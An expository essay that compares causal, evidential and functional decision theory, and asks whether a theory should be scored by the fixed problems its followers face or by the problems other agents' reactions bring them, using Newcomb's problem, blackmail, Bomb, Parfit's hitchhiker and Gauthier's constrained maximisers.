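# Ranking decision theories when other agents adapt to the theory you follow

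## How decision theories are scored, and why the problems may depend on the theory

A decision theory is a general rule for choosing among acts when the outcome is uncertain. Under most theories that philosophers defend today, the agent gives each possible outcome a utility, which is a number for how much the agent wants it. The agent then multiplies each utility by the outcome's probability, adds up the results for each act, and chooses the act with the highest total. The theories differ in which probabilities they use. This makes no difference to most everyday choices, but it starts to matter when somebody has forecast what the agent will do and has already acted on the forecast.

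One natural way to settle the disagreement is to compare how well each theory's followers do on a set of problems. But blackmailers, predictors and potential business partners care which theory a person follows, and they choose whom to approach accordingly. So followers of different theories may not face the same problems.

### One problem, three theories

The physicist William Newcomb invented the standard test case in 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) uses a version in which an agent stands in front of two boxes. Box A is transparent and holds $1,000. Box B is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. A predictor (an agent that forecasts what someone would do and acts on the forecast before they choose) put the million in box B if and only if she expected the agent to leave box A behind. Her forecasts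 have been right 99% of the time, and she has since left. The agent can take box B alone ("one-boxing") or both boxes ("two-boxing").

Under causal decision theory (CDT), an agent chooses the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot affect. Nothing the agent does now can change what is in box B. If *q* is the probability that box B is full, one-boxing is worth *q* × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more, whatever *q* is. A follower of CDT therefore takes both boxes. The predictor has usually predicted this and left box B empty, so the follower usually leaves with $1,000.

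Evidential decision theory (EDT) recommends the act with the best expected outcome conditional on choosing it. If the agent one-boxes, box B is 99% likely to be full, so one-boxing is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000. A follower of EDT therefore takes one box and usually leaves with $1,000,000. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) uses a predictor who is right only 75% of the time, and one-boxing is still worth $750,000, compared with $251,000 for two-boxing. With these payoffs, EDT favours one-boxing whenever the predictor's accuracy is above 50.05%.

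A follower of functional decision theory (FDT), a newer theory, chooses as if she were setting the output of her decision procedure everywhere it is run or predicted. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares contrast this with asking which physical action would turn out best. Yudkowsky and Soares explain the idea with two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Neither affects the other, but both show 7336 for 6288 + 1048 because they compute the same sum. A predictor with a good model of the agent is like the second calculator. When a follower of FDT imagines two-boxing, she imagines that the prediction was different too, so her expected payoffs are the same as under EDT, $990,000 for one-boxing and $11,000 for two-boxing.

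FDT and EDT differ when a correlation doesn't come from a prediction of the agent's decision. Suppose smoking were harmless, but a lesion caused both a taste for smoking and cancer. On the simple version of EDT, an agent who enjoys smoking should abstain, because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion. Followers of CDT and FDT smoke, because a lesion doesn't model anyone's decision. Defenders of EDT have replies to this case, and Yudkowsky and Soares think the case is confused. According to MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, CDT counts only what the act causes, EDT counts every correlation, and the only non-causal correlations FDT counts are those that run through the output of the agent's own algorithm. FDT is also unfinished, because it requires the agent to imagine a fixed mathematical function giving an answer it doesn't give, and Yudkowsky and Soares concede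 that they have no general method for working out what else would then be different.

### What "updateless" adds

In a variant of the problem, box B is transparent as well. The predictor puts the million in it if and only if she expects the agent to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. Followers of CDT who see the million take both boxes. This time followers of EDT do too, because they can already see that box B is full, and taking only that box would give them no further evidence about its contents.

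In the same situation, before the agent looks, a plan to take only box B if it is full and both boxes if it is empty has an expected value of 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $1,000 = $990,010. A plan to take both boxes either way has an expected value of $11,000. An updateless agent follows the policy that looked best before any observation, even when an observation now makes another act look better. When it sees that both boxes are full, it therefore takes only box B and gives up the $1,000 it can see in the other box.

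Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, define a policy as a mapping from observations to acts, and credit the idea of choosing between whole policies to Wei Dai and, before him, David Gauthier. This idea is separate from any about algorithms, and they discuss an updateless variant of CDT. FDT as Yudkowsky and Soares formulate it includes choosing between policies.

Cooper and colleagues point out that if the predictor worked from the agent's DNA at birth, someone reasoning causally at any later date would still plan to two-box, because the prediction has already been made.

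### From payoffs to a score

Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem for more than fifty years without approaching consensus, according to Schwarz's textbook chapter *Evidential and Causal Decision Theory*. Part of the trouble is that the two sides rarely agree on what counts as winning. Sjölander (2026) complains in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that authors often rank theories without defining what it means for one to perform well. Yudkowsky and Soares do define "utility achieved", as the amount an agent would get on average by facing the dilemma repeatedly. This definition covers only one dilemma, so comparing theories over many also requires deciding how much each dilemma counts.

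Write u(T, p) for the payoff that a follower of theory T gets in problem p, and D(p) for the probability of meeting p. If D is the same whichever theory is up for scoring, the result is the fixed score:

fixed score of T = Σₚ D(p) · u(T, p)

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter proposed a formal measure of this kind for machine intelligence. It is an agent's average reward over all suitably well-behaved environments, with more weight on simpler ones. *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues, 2021) keeps the weights and lets the environments simulate the agent. In one of its games, a button appears in a quarter of the rounds, and the agent gains 1 point for pushing it and loses 1 for ignoring it. In the other rounds there is no button, and the game runs a copy of the agent to test whether it would have pushed one. The agent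 loses a point if it would have and gains one if not. An agent that pushes every button averages −0.5 per round, and one that never pushes averages +0.5. So a fixed score can include reactions to what an agent *would* do, provided those reactions are part of u.

The alternative is to let the weights themselves react. Write D_T(p) for the probability that a follower of T meets p once other people have responded to T:

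responsive score of T = Σₚ D_T(p) · u(T, p)

In *On Functional Decision Theory*, Schwarz describes this way of scoring theories but doubts that it vindicates FDT. He notes that followers of FDT may face different kinds of problems from followers of CDT, and that including this difference in the score amounts to asking which rule an engineer should install in an agent to give it the highest total payoff over its lifetime.

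An invented case shows how far the two scores can diverge. Followers of theory K keep their agreements, and followers of theory C break them when they gain by it. A joint project is worth 100 to a follower of K and 120 to a follower of C, and working alone is worth 40 to either. If both face each problem half the time, C scores 80 and K scores 70. Now suppose that partners can tell the two apart and offer the project to followers of K 90% of the time and to followers of C 10% of the time, with the payoffs in each problem unchanged. K then scores 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 40 = 94, and C scores 0.1 × 120 + 0.9 × 40 = 48.

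Another option is to let the theories' followers be one another's environment. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) does this by having them compete in one evolving population.

### Who does the reacting

Some predictors determine the payoffs, as in Newcomb's problem, where the predictor offers everyone the same two boxes and decides how much money to put in them based on her forecast. She might make that forecast by inspecting the agent. In Schwarz's textbook version, she scans the agent's brain the night before, and Sjölander suggests eye movements and body language as well as neural activity. She could also use cruder methods. MacAskill imagines a predictor who knows how the agent chose in the past, or merely that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box. Such a predictor forecasts the act and may not know the reasoning behind it.

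A threat earns money only if the target gives in, and carrying it out often hurts the extortionist, so an extortionist who can tell payers from refusers has reason to leave refusers alone. People learn who pays from past payments and reputation. Soares and Fallenstein imagine a target that is a program, and a blackmailer who reads its source code and makes the threat only when confident that the program will pay.

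Cooperators look for partners who will do their share after the other side has done its own. For example, a driver may rescue a stranded traveller only if she believes his promise to pay her in town. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, the driver can detect lies with 99% accuracy, whereas most real partners rely on references and a track record. The extreme case is shared code, where two copies of one program facing the same choice can each predict what the other will do by working out their own choice. Partial knowledge matters too, as in Soares and Fallenstein's example of programmers who can tell with 90% accuracy whether an artificial agent they built will cooperate with them.

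All of this makes D depend on T only if the theory leaves some trace that others pick up, and an accurate forecast is no proof of that. Take a predictor who works from age, sex and education. She might do well because these happen to go with two-boxing, yet if a course in decision theory converted the whole population to EDT, her forecasts would not budge. Sjölander builds this into his own measure, which is the average utility a population would get if some policy, such as education, set everyone's theory to d. In Newcomb's problem the followers of CDT come out ahead of the followers of EDT exactly when

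Δ < x/z

where Δ is how much a switch from EDT to CDT raises the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing, x is the small sum and z the large one. With $1,000 and $1,000,000 the threshold is 0.1 percentage points. A very faint trace is enough to reverse the ranking, at least with stakes this lopsided.

### What exactly changes

Other agents' reactions to a theory can change the payoffs inside a problem, as when the predictor leaves box B empty. They can also change the chance of meeting the problem, as when a blackmailer skips agents who won't pay and targets those who will. Finally, they can create the problem, as with an extortion program that nobody would write if no agents paid. Formally, a problem that nobody has built has D_T(p) = 0, but a list of test problems drawn up in advance may omit a trap that someone later designs to exploit the top-ranked theory.

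How we count problems partly determines whether a predictor's influence appears in the payoffs or in the chances of meeting each problem, and it can change which theory scores higher. If Newcomb's problem counts as one problem that everybody meets, one-boxers average $990,000 and two-boxers $11,000. If it counts as two problems, one with a full box and one with an empty box, the two-boxer does $1,000 better in each. The predictor's influence then appears in D_T, where one-boxers meet the full box 99% of the time and two-boxers 1% of the time. The responsive score is the same either way, but the fixed score now favors two-boxing by $1,000 under any weights that are the same for both theories. Defenders of two-boxing in effect use the two-problem count when they reply, in the words of Schwarz's textbook, that the rich one-boxers "were given great options".

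### Three views of the comparison

On one view, a choice should be judged by the problem the agent actually faces. Someone who already faces the full box, or the blackmailer, chooses well by taking the best option still open. They may be lucky to have a character that leads to better problems, but that does not make a worse choice rational.

A rival view is that a theory's score should reflect the problems it attracts. If following T invites threats or drives partners away, those losses count against T, and D_T gives the right weights.

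Others doubt that any fixed set of problems gives a neutral ranking. For almost any theory, there is an environment that favours it. Schwarz gives the example of an environment where somebody sets out to punish followers of FDT. The choice of problems, or of which reactions to allow, therefore determines much of the ranking.

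## The view that a choice should be judged in the problem as it stands

*Counterfactuals and Two Kinds of Expected Utility* (Gibbard and Harper 1981, first published in 1978) bases a theory of rational choice on what would happen if a person performed each act open to her. This theory became one of the standard versions of CDT. In Newcomb's problem, taking both boxes would bring $1,000 more than taking only box B, whether box B is full or empty.

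One-boxers reply that they end up richer than two-boxers. Lewis answers in *Why Ain'cha Rich?* (1981) that two-boxers "never were given any choice about whether to have a million". Box B was already empty when they chose, because the predictor had reserved the million for people she expected to choose badly. Following Gibbard and Harper, Lewis concludes that if an accurate predictor pays people she expects to be irrational, irrational people will get rich, and their wealth doesn't show that they chose well.

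Lewis then concluded that one-boxers don't have to accept this moral. He looked for a mirror image of Newcomb's problem, in which the predictor leaves the million for people she expects to choose irrationally *by EDT's standard*. No such problem is possible, because a convincing promise of a million for some act is enough to make EDT recommend that act. Let *a* be the probability of the million given one-boxing, and *b* its probability given two-boxing. EDT favours one-boxing when *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.001, which is $1,000 divided by $1,000,000. If it does, two-boxing is the irrational act, so this predictor pays two-boxers. That puts *a* near 0 and *b* near 1, which contradicts the assumption that *a* is greater than *b*. Supposing that EDT favours two-boxing, or that the two acts tie, also leads to a contradiction.

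Followers of CDT can knowingly face a predictor who makes rational people poor, whereas followers of EDT can face one only if she takes them by surprise. Lewis called this a standoff because each side can consistently keep its own interpretation of the one-boxers' wealth.

Yudkowsky and Soares accept that a predictor could enrich the followers of a silly rule, such as always picking the act that comes first in the alphabet. But they argue that this rule's results in other problems already show it is bad, whereas the rationality of one-boxing is still in dispute. They also deny that the extra $1,000 is neutral evidence, because finding it requires imagining the act changing while the prediction stays the same, and followers of FDT don't imagine alternatives that way. They're right about this, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because the million and the extra thousand are each convincing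 to people who already imagine alternatives in the way that favors that sum.

### Paying one dollar

The view is more persuasive when nothing is hidden from the agent. Schwarz imagines someone whose indiscretion would ruin her if it became public, and a blackmailer who will keep quiet for a single payment of $1. The blackmailer predicts people's responses extremely well but not perfectly, so he occasionally threatens someone who won't pay. The victim is certain she will never be in a similar situation again, so refusing can't deter future blackmailers. Schwarz thinks she should obviously pay. Under FDT, she should refuse, because people who refuse rarely receive such threats. Schwarz asks how that is even relevant, since she has already received one and can't choose not to have received it.

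Whether a follower of FDT would refuse depends on the cost of ruin and on the targeting error ε, the probability that a selective extortionist threatens a refuser by mistake. If he threatens every payer, a payer loses $1, and a refuser loses ε times the cost of ruin on average. If ruin costs $1,000,000, refusing is the better policy only when ε is below one in a million. A commenter raised this point in October 2022, and Schwarz answered that his example only needs a blackmailer reliable enough for FDT to recommend refusal. That seems right, since for any finite cost of ruin, some error rate is low enough to make refusing the better policy.

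Suppose ε is one in ten million. Ten million payers lose $1 each, or $10 million in all. Among ten million refusers, one loses $1 million and the others lose nothing. Refusers as a group lose a tenth as much as payers, but the unlucky refuser loses a million times as much as any one payer. Defenders of FDT reply that Schwarz looks only at the unlucky refuser, and that her case should count for one ten-millionth of the total because that is how often it happens.

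Schwarz grants that purely selfish followers of FDT often do better on average across a population, but he treats that as the answer to an engineer's question about which agent to build. In a January 2019 comment, he proposed comparing results across a wide range of problems, "no matter how these problems came about", which he considers a somewhat better test for a decision theory. Selfish followers of CDT generally win on this test. He added that he couldn't prove his test was better.

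This amounts to a fixed score in which the problem starts after the threat has arrived. Followers of CDT are more or less guaranteed to do well on it, for the same reason that two-boxers do better when the full box and the empty box count as separate problems. The score doesn't reflect how much more often blackmailers threaten followers of CDT. Schwarz leaves this out deliberately, because he thinks how an agent got into a situation usually doesn't affect what she should do in it.

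### Refusing out of pride

Refusers seem to do well, which is a bit odd if refusing is irrational. Situations like blackmail and the prisoner's dilemma probably came up often in human evolution, so we might expect selection to have favoured people who refuse threats and cooperate. Schwarz suggests that it may have done so by changing what people want. Someone proud enough to prefer ruin to giving in will refuse a blackmailer under ordinary CDT, since refusing gets her the outcome she likes better. Blackmailers who know this leave her alone, just as they leave followers of FDT alone.

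He treats a prisoner's dilemma between two clones the same way. If both stay silent, each serves 1 year, and if both confess, each serves 5. If only one confesses, she goes free and the other serves 10. A selfish follower of CDT confesses. But suppose she cares about her clone's sentence as much as her own, and so wants to minimize their total. If the clone stays silent, her own silence brings the total to 2 years instead of 10. If the clone confesses, the total is 10 whatever she does. So she has a reason to stay silent and no reason to confess. Schwarz says that if he were designing a successful agent for a world like ours, it would follow CDT and care what happens to others. It would still two-box in Newcomb's problem, but he thinks that situation practically never arises.

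This undercuts one argument for FDT, because if proud followers of CDT also escape blackmail, the fact that refusers do well is no evidence about which theory they follow. It also means the responsive distribution D_T depends on more than T, because extortionists react to a person's desires as well as her theory.

But the proposal doesn't settle what a person without pride should do, and Schwarz still thinks she should pay. Scores are also harder to compare when desires can vary, because a score measures how much agents get of what they want. Suppose a blackmailer threatens the proud agent by mistake and ruins her. She chose the outcome that was better by her own standards, but not by those of a designer who gave her pride so that she would keep her money, since she has lost nearly all of it.

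The October 2022 commenter similarly objected that repairing a theory's results by editing the utility function erases the distinction between goals and strategies. The commenter wanted to treat thought experiments like unit tests in programming, each taking a strategy and returning a score, and claimed that only FDT passes them all. Schwarz replied that somebody still has to decide what counts as passing, and that by his standard FDT fails every test in his post.

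Pride also fails to distinguish between kinds of extortionist. To refuse a $1 demand when ruin costs $1,000,000, a follower of CDT has to value not giving in at more than $999,999. Somebody that proud will also refuse an indiscriminate extortionist, who makes threats regardless of how he expects the target to respond, even though refusing him deters nothing. A follower of FDT would pay him. A designer could limit the pride to extortionists who select their targets by expected response, but she would first have to work out when refusing is beneficial, which is the calculation FDT requires of the agent. Schwarz has therefore explained how refusers can prosper under CDT, but his explanation leaves the disputed calculation to whoever shapes their desires.

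### Bomb

William MacAskill's *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* contains a case in which an agent who follows FDT dies. She must take one of two open boxes. The left box holds a bomb, and if she takes it she will burn slowly to death. The right box is empty, and taking it costs $100. A predictor who died long ago simulated the agent, put a bomb in the left box if the simulation took the right one, and otherwise left both boxes empty. The predictor's failure rate is one in a trillion trillion. In a note, the predictor told the agent that she had predicted "right" and so had put the bomb in the left box. The agent has a happy life, is the only person left in the universe, and will never face another prediction.

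Followers of CDT and EDT pay the $100. According to MacAskill, a follower of FDT takes the left box. She reasons that if her algorithm's output were "left", the simulation's output would have been "left" too, so there would be no bomb and she would save $100. MacAskill thinks this violates a principle that any decision theory should respect. The principle, which he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, is that an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest utility. To readers who think nobody should be completely certain of anything, he replies that a similar principle for near-certainty would support the same objection.

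Abram Demski, who defends FDT, argued in the comments on the critique that an agent should be scored by the probabilities that define the problem, before she reads the note. An agent who would take the right box always pays $100, while one who would take the left box loses nothing except in one case out of a trillion trillion, when she burns to death. So "left" is the better plan unless burning to death is worse than losing $100 trillion trillion. Demski compares an agent who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at excellent odds, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. He also thinks that anyone who poses a decision problem should be able to say how agents get into it, and should judge them on how they handle that whole process.

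MacAskill gave a counterexample to scoring by earlier probabilities. Someone expects to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, tries both, and finds that she prefers hummus. By her earlier probabilities, he argues, she should still choose avocado. Demski replied that a plan can depend on what the agent learns, and that "choose whichever I turn out to like" is the best plan even by the earlier probabilities. Planning ahead and deciding on the spot lead to the same choice of sandwich because nobody is predicting the choice. They can differ when what an agent would do on seeing something affects how likely she is to see it.

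Bomb also doesn't specify what the simulation saw, which another commenter asked about. If it saw no bomb, the prediction depended only on what the agent does when there is no bomb. She can take the right box on seeing one without having changed the prediction, and an updateless agent would do so. If the simulation saw a bomb, an agent who sees one can't tell whether she is the simulation. A selfish agent should still take the right box, since her choice matters to her only if she is real. The commenter conceded that an updateless agent, as usually defined, can't be selfish in this sense, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking anyone in them as itself. *Functional Decision Theory: Not Even Wrong, Also Wrong* (2026), an essay by a critic of FDT, stipulates that the simulation isn't conscious, so a conscious agent knows that she is real.

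The same essay describes a case where the appeal to rarity doesn't help FDT. Everyone in the world falls into a deep sleep. A predictor who is right 99.9% of the time simulates one of the sleepers, and wakes her only if he expects her to cut off her own leg thirty years later, for no benefit. She wakes, and FDT implies that thirty years later she should cut off her leg. In Bomb, a follower of FDT burns only if the predictor makes a rare error, but here she loses her leg when the predictor is right. Her defenders need the broader claim that people who would keep the leg almost never wake up, so cutting it off is the better plan for anyone who values waking more than the leg. The essay replies that she is already awake, and nothing she does to her leg can make that more likely.

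### Acts, characters and decision procedures

MacAskill suspects that part of the dispute arises because people may be judging different things, such as acts, characters, rules or ways of making decisions. The standard for success can also differ from a good method for meeting it. In chess, a player succeeds by checkmating the opponent, but a player who wants to win does better by following rules of thumb, such as not bringing the queen out too early.

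MacAskill finds several different claims in the passages where Yudkowsky and Soares write that FDT gets more utility. Sometimes they mean an average over many repetitions of one dilemma, and sometimes what the agent would get in possible worlds other than her own. Most often they seem to mean that an agent who runs FDT will get the most utility over her lifetime. MacAskill objects that this is a claim about decision procedures, whereas CDT and EDT are meant as accounts of which acts are right. He also doubts that it's true, because the best procedure depends on what the world is like. In a world that burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope that his child followed something else. No human brain could do the calculations for any of these theories at every moment, so the best procedure for a person is mostly a set of shortcuts.

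MacAskill's own proposal, global CDT, applies CDT separately to each kind of thing being judged, such as acts, characters and procedures. On this view, defecting in a prisoner's dilemma can be the right act even if a cooperator is the right sort of person to be, for instance because others can recognize cooperators and offer them more chances to cooperate. If MacAskill is right, the responsive score is a good way to rank characters and procedures, but not to decide which act is right.

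Demski thinks this distinction clarifies the argument for FDT but doesn't block it. He holds that the levels should agree, so that the best procedure follows the best policy and the best policy takes the best acts. In many of the disputed cases, a follower of CDT who could choose a procedure for later problems would choose FDT, as would a follower of FDT. Demski counts this against CDT. MacAskill accepts that an irrational act can come from a disposition it was rational to have.

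### The coconut

Derek Parfit defended the same combination against David Gauthier, who held that an act is rational if it comes from a disposition that benefits the agent. In *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), Parfit imagines two people on a desert island who can read each other's intentions. One keeps threatening to explode a bomb to make the other his slave. She can stay free only by becoming someone who ignores threats, and she manages it. Then, in a momentary lapse, he threatens to blow them both to pieces unless she gives him a coconut. Parfit agrees that it was rational for her to become a threat-ignorer, but he thinks it would be irrational to ignore this threat.

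He tries several ways of stating Gauthier's view. On the first, acting on the disposition is rational if she had good reason to acquire it. She should then let the man threatening her kill them both, and Gauthier at one time accepted this. Gauthier later required that she still have reason to believe that acquiring the disposition made her life go better. This seems to allow her to give in, since the disposition is about to kill her. But suppose that it saved her life some years ago, and that a rescue party has just landed, so handing over the coconut no longer leads to slavery. Her life has still gone better on the whole because of the disposition, so she is still supposed to die. Finally, Gauthier could require that the disposition be good for her *now*. This spares her, but it also permits people to break any promise they can break quickly and in secret, because being trustworthy benefits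 them while they negotiate but may not when they have to keep the promise. Gauthier's whole aim was to show that keeping such promises is rational.

Parfit thinks that all the benefits come from having the disposition, and that the acts it leads to are "merely the unwelcome side-effects". In another of his examples, a robber threatens to kill a man's children unless he opens his safe. The man takes a drug that makes him temporarily insane, and the robber, who watched him take it, sees that threats are now pointless. While still drugged, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. Taking the drug was rational, but burning the manuscripts had no good effects, and Parfit finds it very hard to believe that the burning was rational just because a useful state of mind produced it. David Lewis had taken a similar view of nuclear deterrence. He thought that intending to retaliate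 could be rational even if retaliating was not. *On the Rationalist Solution to Gregory Kavka's Toxin Puzzle* argues that thinking of the intention as a promise to oneself doesn't help justify the act either, because an intention isn't a promise that one has to honour.

A follower of FDT can agree with Parfit about the manuscripts, because the robber reacts to the drug and not to a forecast of what will happen to the papers. The man with the bomb, however, reacts to a forecast of the islander's act itself. If she would hand over the coconut at the last moment, she isn't a threat-ignorer, and he could have predicted that too. Refusing is therefore part of what protects her. Her death results from a rare mistake in his prediction, and should be weighed by how rare such mistakes are. Yudkowsky and Soares openly accept the consequence. Their follower of FDT refuses to pay a sufficiently accurate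 blackmailer even while she holds the letter and knows that he predicted wrongly. They defend her refusal on the ground that it is advantageous to be that kind of agent. Parfit's question is why that should make the act rational once the advantage has gone.

Parfit also reports an objection from Shelly Kagan that bears on Demski's point about followers of CDT choosing FDT. Gauthier had argued that, under the standard theory of self-interest, people should believe his theory instead. Kagan replied that if the standard theory is true, Gauthier's is false, and if the standard theory is false, it doesn't matter what people should believe under it. Parfit adds an example in which a demon rewards anyone who believes that an act is rational only if the agent is called Bertie and is wearing a pink bow tie. This belief would be false even though people would benefit from holding it.

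Kagan's objection works against anyone who argues that FDT must be correct because followers of CDT would choose it. It has less force against Yudkowsky and Soares, who start from how well agents do and don't fault a theory when someone rewards or punishes agents for the procedure they use. The demon rewards agents for holding a belief, whatever they go on to do, so Yudkowsky and Soares could set those rewards aside. But they would then need a principled way to separate rewards for what agents do from rewards for how they think.

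## The view that a theory must answer for the problems it attracts

In a case Derek Parfit introduced in *Reasons and Persons*, a driver will rescue a stranded hitchhiker only if she expects him to pay her afterwards. She cares about what he will do once he is safe, not how he reasons. The case is probably the plainest example of a choice that some people never get to make because of how they would make it.

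In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, an agent is dying in the desert, and dying would be as bad for her as losing $1,000,000. A driver offers her a ride to the city if she agrees to withdraw $1,000 there and hand it over. The driver can't enforce the agreement but can detect lies with 99% accuracy by reading faces. Once the agent is in the city, paying gets her nothing more, so a follower of CDT keeps the money. A follower of EDT also keeps it, because she already knows she is safe and paying would be evidence only that she is $1,000 poorer. Both can work this out while they are still in the desert, so neither can honestly promise to pay, and the driver usually leaves them there. A follower of FDT would pay, so she can honestly promise to and usually gets the ride.

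Suppose the driver meets 100 people who would pay and 100 who promise to but wouldn't, and is right about 99 in each group. Then 99 promise-keepers and one promise-breaker reach the city. If we start scoring there, the promise-breaker comes out $1,000 ahead of each promise-keeper. But if we start in the desert, we also count the people who died there, and promise-keepers lose $10,990 on average while promise-breakers lose $990,000. With these stakes, promise-keepers do better on the second score as long as the driver is right more than about 50.03% of the time.

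The driver does have to predict whether the hitchhiker will actually pay. Philosophers often call the hitchhiker "transparent", and Greene (2013) argues in *Rationality and Success* that this should mean others can reliably predict her, not that they can see her beliefs, dispositions or intentions. If the driver could see only present intentions, a hitchhiker who sincerely meant to pay and then changed her mind on arrival would get the ride for free.

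Yudkowsky and Soares point out that the choice in the city has the same structure as the version of Newcomb's problem with two transparent boxes. In both, someone provides a benefit worth $1,000,000 only if she expects the agent to give up $1,000 after receiving it. Yet some philosophers would pay the driver but take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that this is because of framing, since one story makes us picture a death in the desert and a betrayed rescuer, while the other makes us picture cash in a box. They conclude that we shouldn't put much faith in such intuitions. That seems right, but it also makes the hitchhiker case weaker evidence for FDT. A follower of CDT who cares about keeping her word will pay too. To test the theories, we have to imagine a hitchhiker who cares nothing for the driver or her own promise, and it's much less obvious that this hitchhiker should pay.

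### Gauthier's constrained maximisers

The best-known defence of cooperators is in chapter VI of David Gauthier's *Morals by Agreement* (1986). Gauthier was answering the Foole, a character in Hobbes's *Leviathan* who asks why he should keep an agreement when he would gain by breaking it. Gauthier compares two dispositions. A straightforward maximiser always does whatever has the highest expected utility for her at the time. A constrained maximiser keeps mutually beneficial agreements with people she believes are also constrained maximisers. With everyone else she acts as a straightforward maximiser would, so she defects against anyone she expects to defect.

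MacIntosh's *Two Gauthiers?* separates the argument into two steps. The first is that it is rational to acquire the disposition because it brings the highest utility a person can practically get in dealings with others who share it. Showing this is mostly a matter of calculating utilities. The second is that once a person has the disposition, it is rational to act on it.

In a two-person prisoner's dilemma, someone who defects against a cooperator gets 1, and the cooperator gets 0. If both cooperate, each gets u″, and if both defect, each gets u′, where 1 > u″ > u′ > 0. Defecting therefore gives a higher payoff whatever the other person does. Let r be the share of constrained maximisers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognise each other with probability p and cooperate. Otherwise they both defect. When a constrained maximiser meets a straightforward maximiser, with probability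 q she mistakes him for a constrained maximiser and cooperates while he defects. Otherwise they both defect.

Both types get u′ in an encounter where nobody cooperates, so it is easiest to count gains and losses from there. A constrained maximiser gains u″ − u′ whenever she and another constrained maximiser recognise each other, and loses u′ whenever a straightforward maximiser fools her. A straightforward maximiser gains 1 − u′ whenever he fools someone. On average, they get:

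constrained: u′ + r·p·(u″ − u′) − (1 − r)·q·u′

straightforward: u′ + r·q·(1 − u′)

Setting the first above the second and dividing through by r·q·(u″ − u′) gives Gauthier's condition:

p/q > (1 − u′)/(u″ − u′) + (1 − r)·u′/(r·(u″ − u′))

The first term on the right compares what an exploiter gains with what cooperators gain. The second comes from what constrained maximisers lose to exploiters. It grows as constrained maximisers become rarer, because they then meet more people who might fool them and fewer who can make up the loss.

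With u′ = 1/3 and u″ = 2/3, the right-hand side simplifies to 1 + 1/r. If half the population are constrained maximisers, they have to recognise each other more than 3 times as often as straightforward maximisers fool them. If only a tenth are, the ratio has to be above 11. Even if almost all are, it has to be above 2.

Suppose p is 0.6 and q is 0.1, so that the ratio is 6. The average payoffs then depend on who else is there:

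| Share of constrained maximisers | Constrained maximiser gets | Straightforward maximiser gets |
|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.417 | 0.367 |
| One fifth | 0.347 | 0.347 |
| One tenth | 0.323 | 0.340 |

The dispositions and people's readability are the same in every row, but constrained maximisers do better only when they make up more than a fifth of the population. If people copied whichever type was doing better, constrained maximisers would spread when they started above a fifth and die out when they started below it. Choosing the better disposition therefore requires knowing which ones other people have.

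In the half-and-half population, 30% of a constrained maximiser's encounters are with a partner who will cooperate with her, compared with 5% of a straightforward maximiser's. He gets more from each such partner, 1 instead of 2/3, but finds them only a sixth as often. This illustrates the responsive distribution D_T, because the two types draw from the same population but face different situations.

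The advantage also depends on how hard it is to pretend. A straightforward maximiser who passed for a constrained one 60% of the time would average 0.533 in the half-and-half population, more than either type averages in the table. Gauthier assumed that people are "translucent", meaning that others can read their dispositions with better than random success but not with certainty. That is plausible for people who know each other, but it implies only that p is greater than q, and his condition requires a good deal more.

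### Greene's experiments on theories

So far the question has been which disposition leaves people better off, which Schwarz would call an engineer's question. Greene (2018), in *Success-First Decision Theories*, tries to make it a question about rationality as well, by treating decision theorists as scientists who test how well different ways of deciding bring about whatever the agent values. A pharmacist varies the drug, holds other influences constant and measures the effect on the disease. Someone comparing choices has to decide which factor to vary, as the pharmacist varies the drug.

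We could vary only the act and hold fixed everything it doesn't cause. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing then earns $1,000 more than one-boxing, as followers of CDT say.

The experiment could also vary the theory you follow, comparing people who follow different theories while the predictor forecasts each group accurately. People whose theory recommends one-boxing tend to get the million, and the others tend to get the thousand. This result is as causal as the first. So Greene thinks that someone with causal sympathies can one-box, and that the debate over whether expected utility should be causal or evidential distracts from the real disagreement, which is about what to vary.

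EDT also makes people rich in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, but Greene doesn't think this shows that EDT is right, because its followers end up poor when both boxes are transparent. He wants a theory whose followers do well in both versions and also smoke in the smoking-lesion case. Which theory people follow doesn't affect whether they have the lesion, so those who follow a theory that rules out smoking only miss out on the pleasure.

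One difficulty is that rational choice depends on the agent's beliefs, while an experiment's outcome depends on the facts. Greene's solution is to describe the agent's beliefs in as much detail as the problem needs, imagine a situation in which they are accurate, and work out how well each theory's followers would do on average. Philosophers already do something like this implicitly. Nozick originally stipulated only that the agent has enormous confidence in the predictor, and it doesn't follow that one-boxers get rich unless that confidence is justified.

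Greene also excludes experiments that reward or punish people simply for the theory they follow. If a demon kills followers of CDT, that is no more evidence against CDT than poisoning all and only the patients who took a flu drug would be evidence against the drug. This doesn't exclude the desert driver, who responds to the payment she expects and would pick up a follower of any theory who was going to pay.

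This helps Greene answer the objection that such problems reward irrationality. Newcomb's predictor pays people she expects to one-box. Paying people she expected to be irrational would be a different problem. People who judge rationality by the effects of acts can still say that one-boxing is irrational, but Greene thinks they should then accept that rational people end up poorer, without blaming the predictor.

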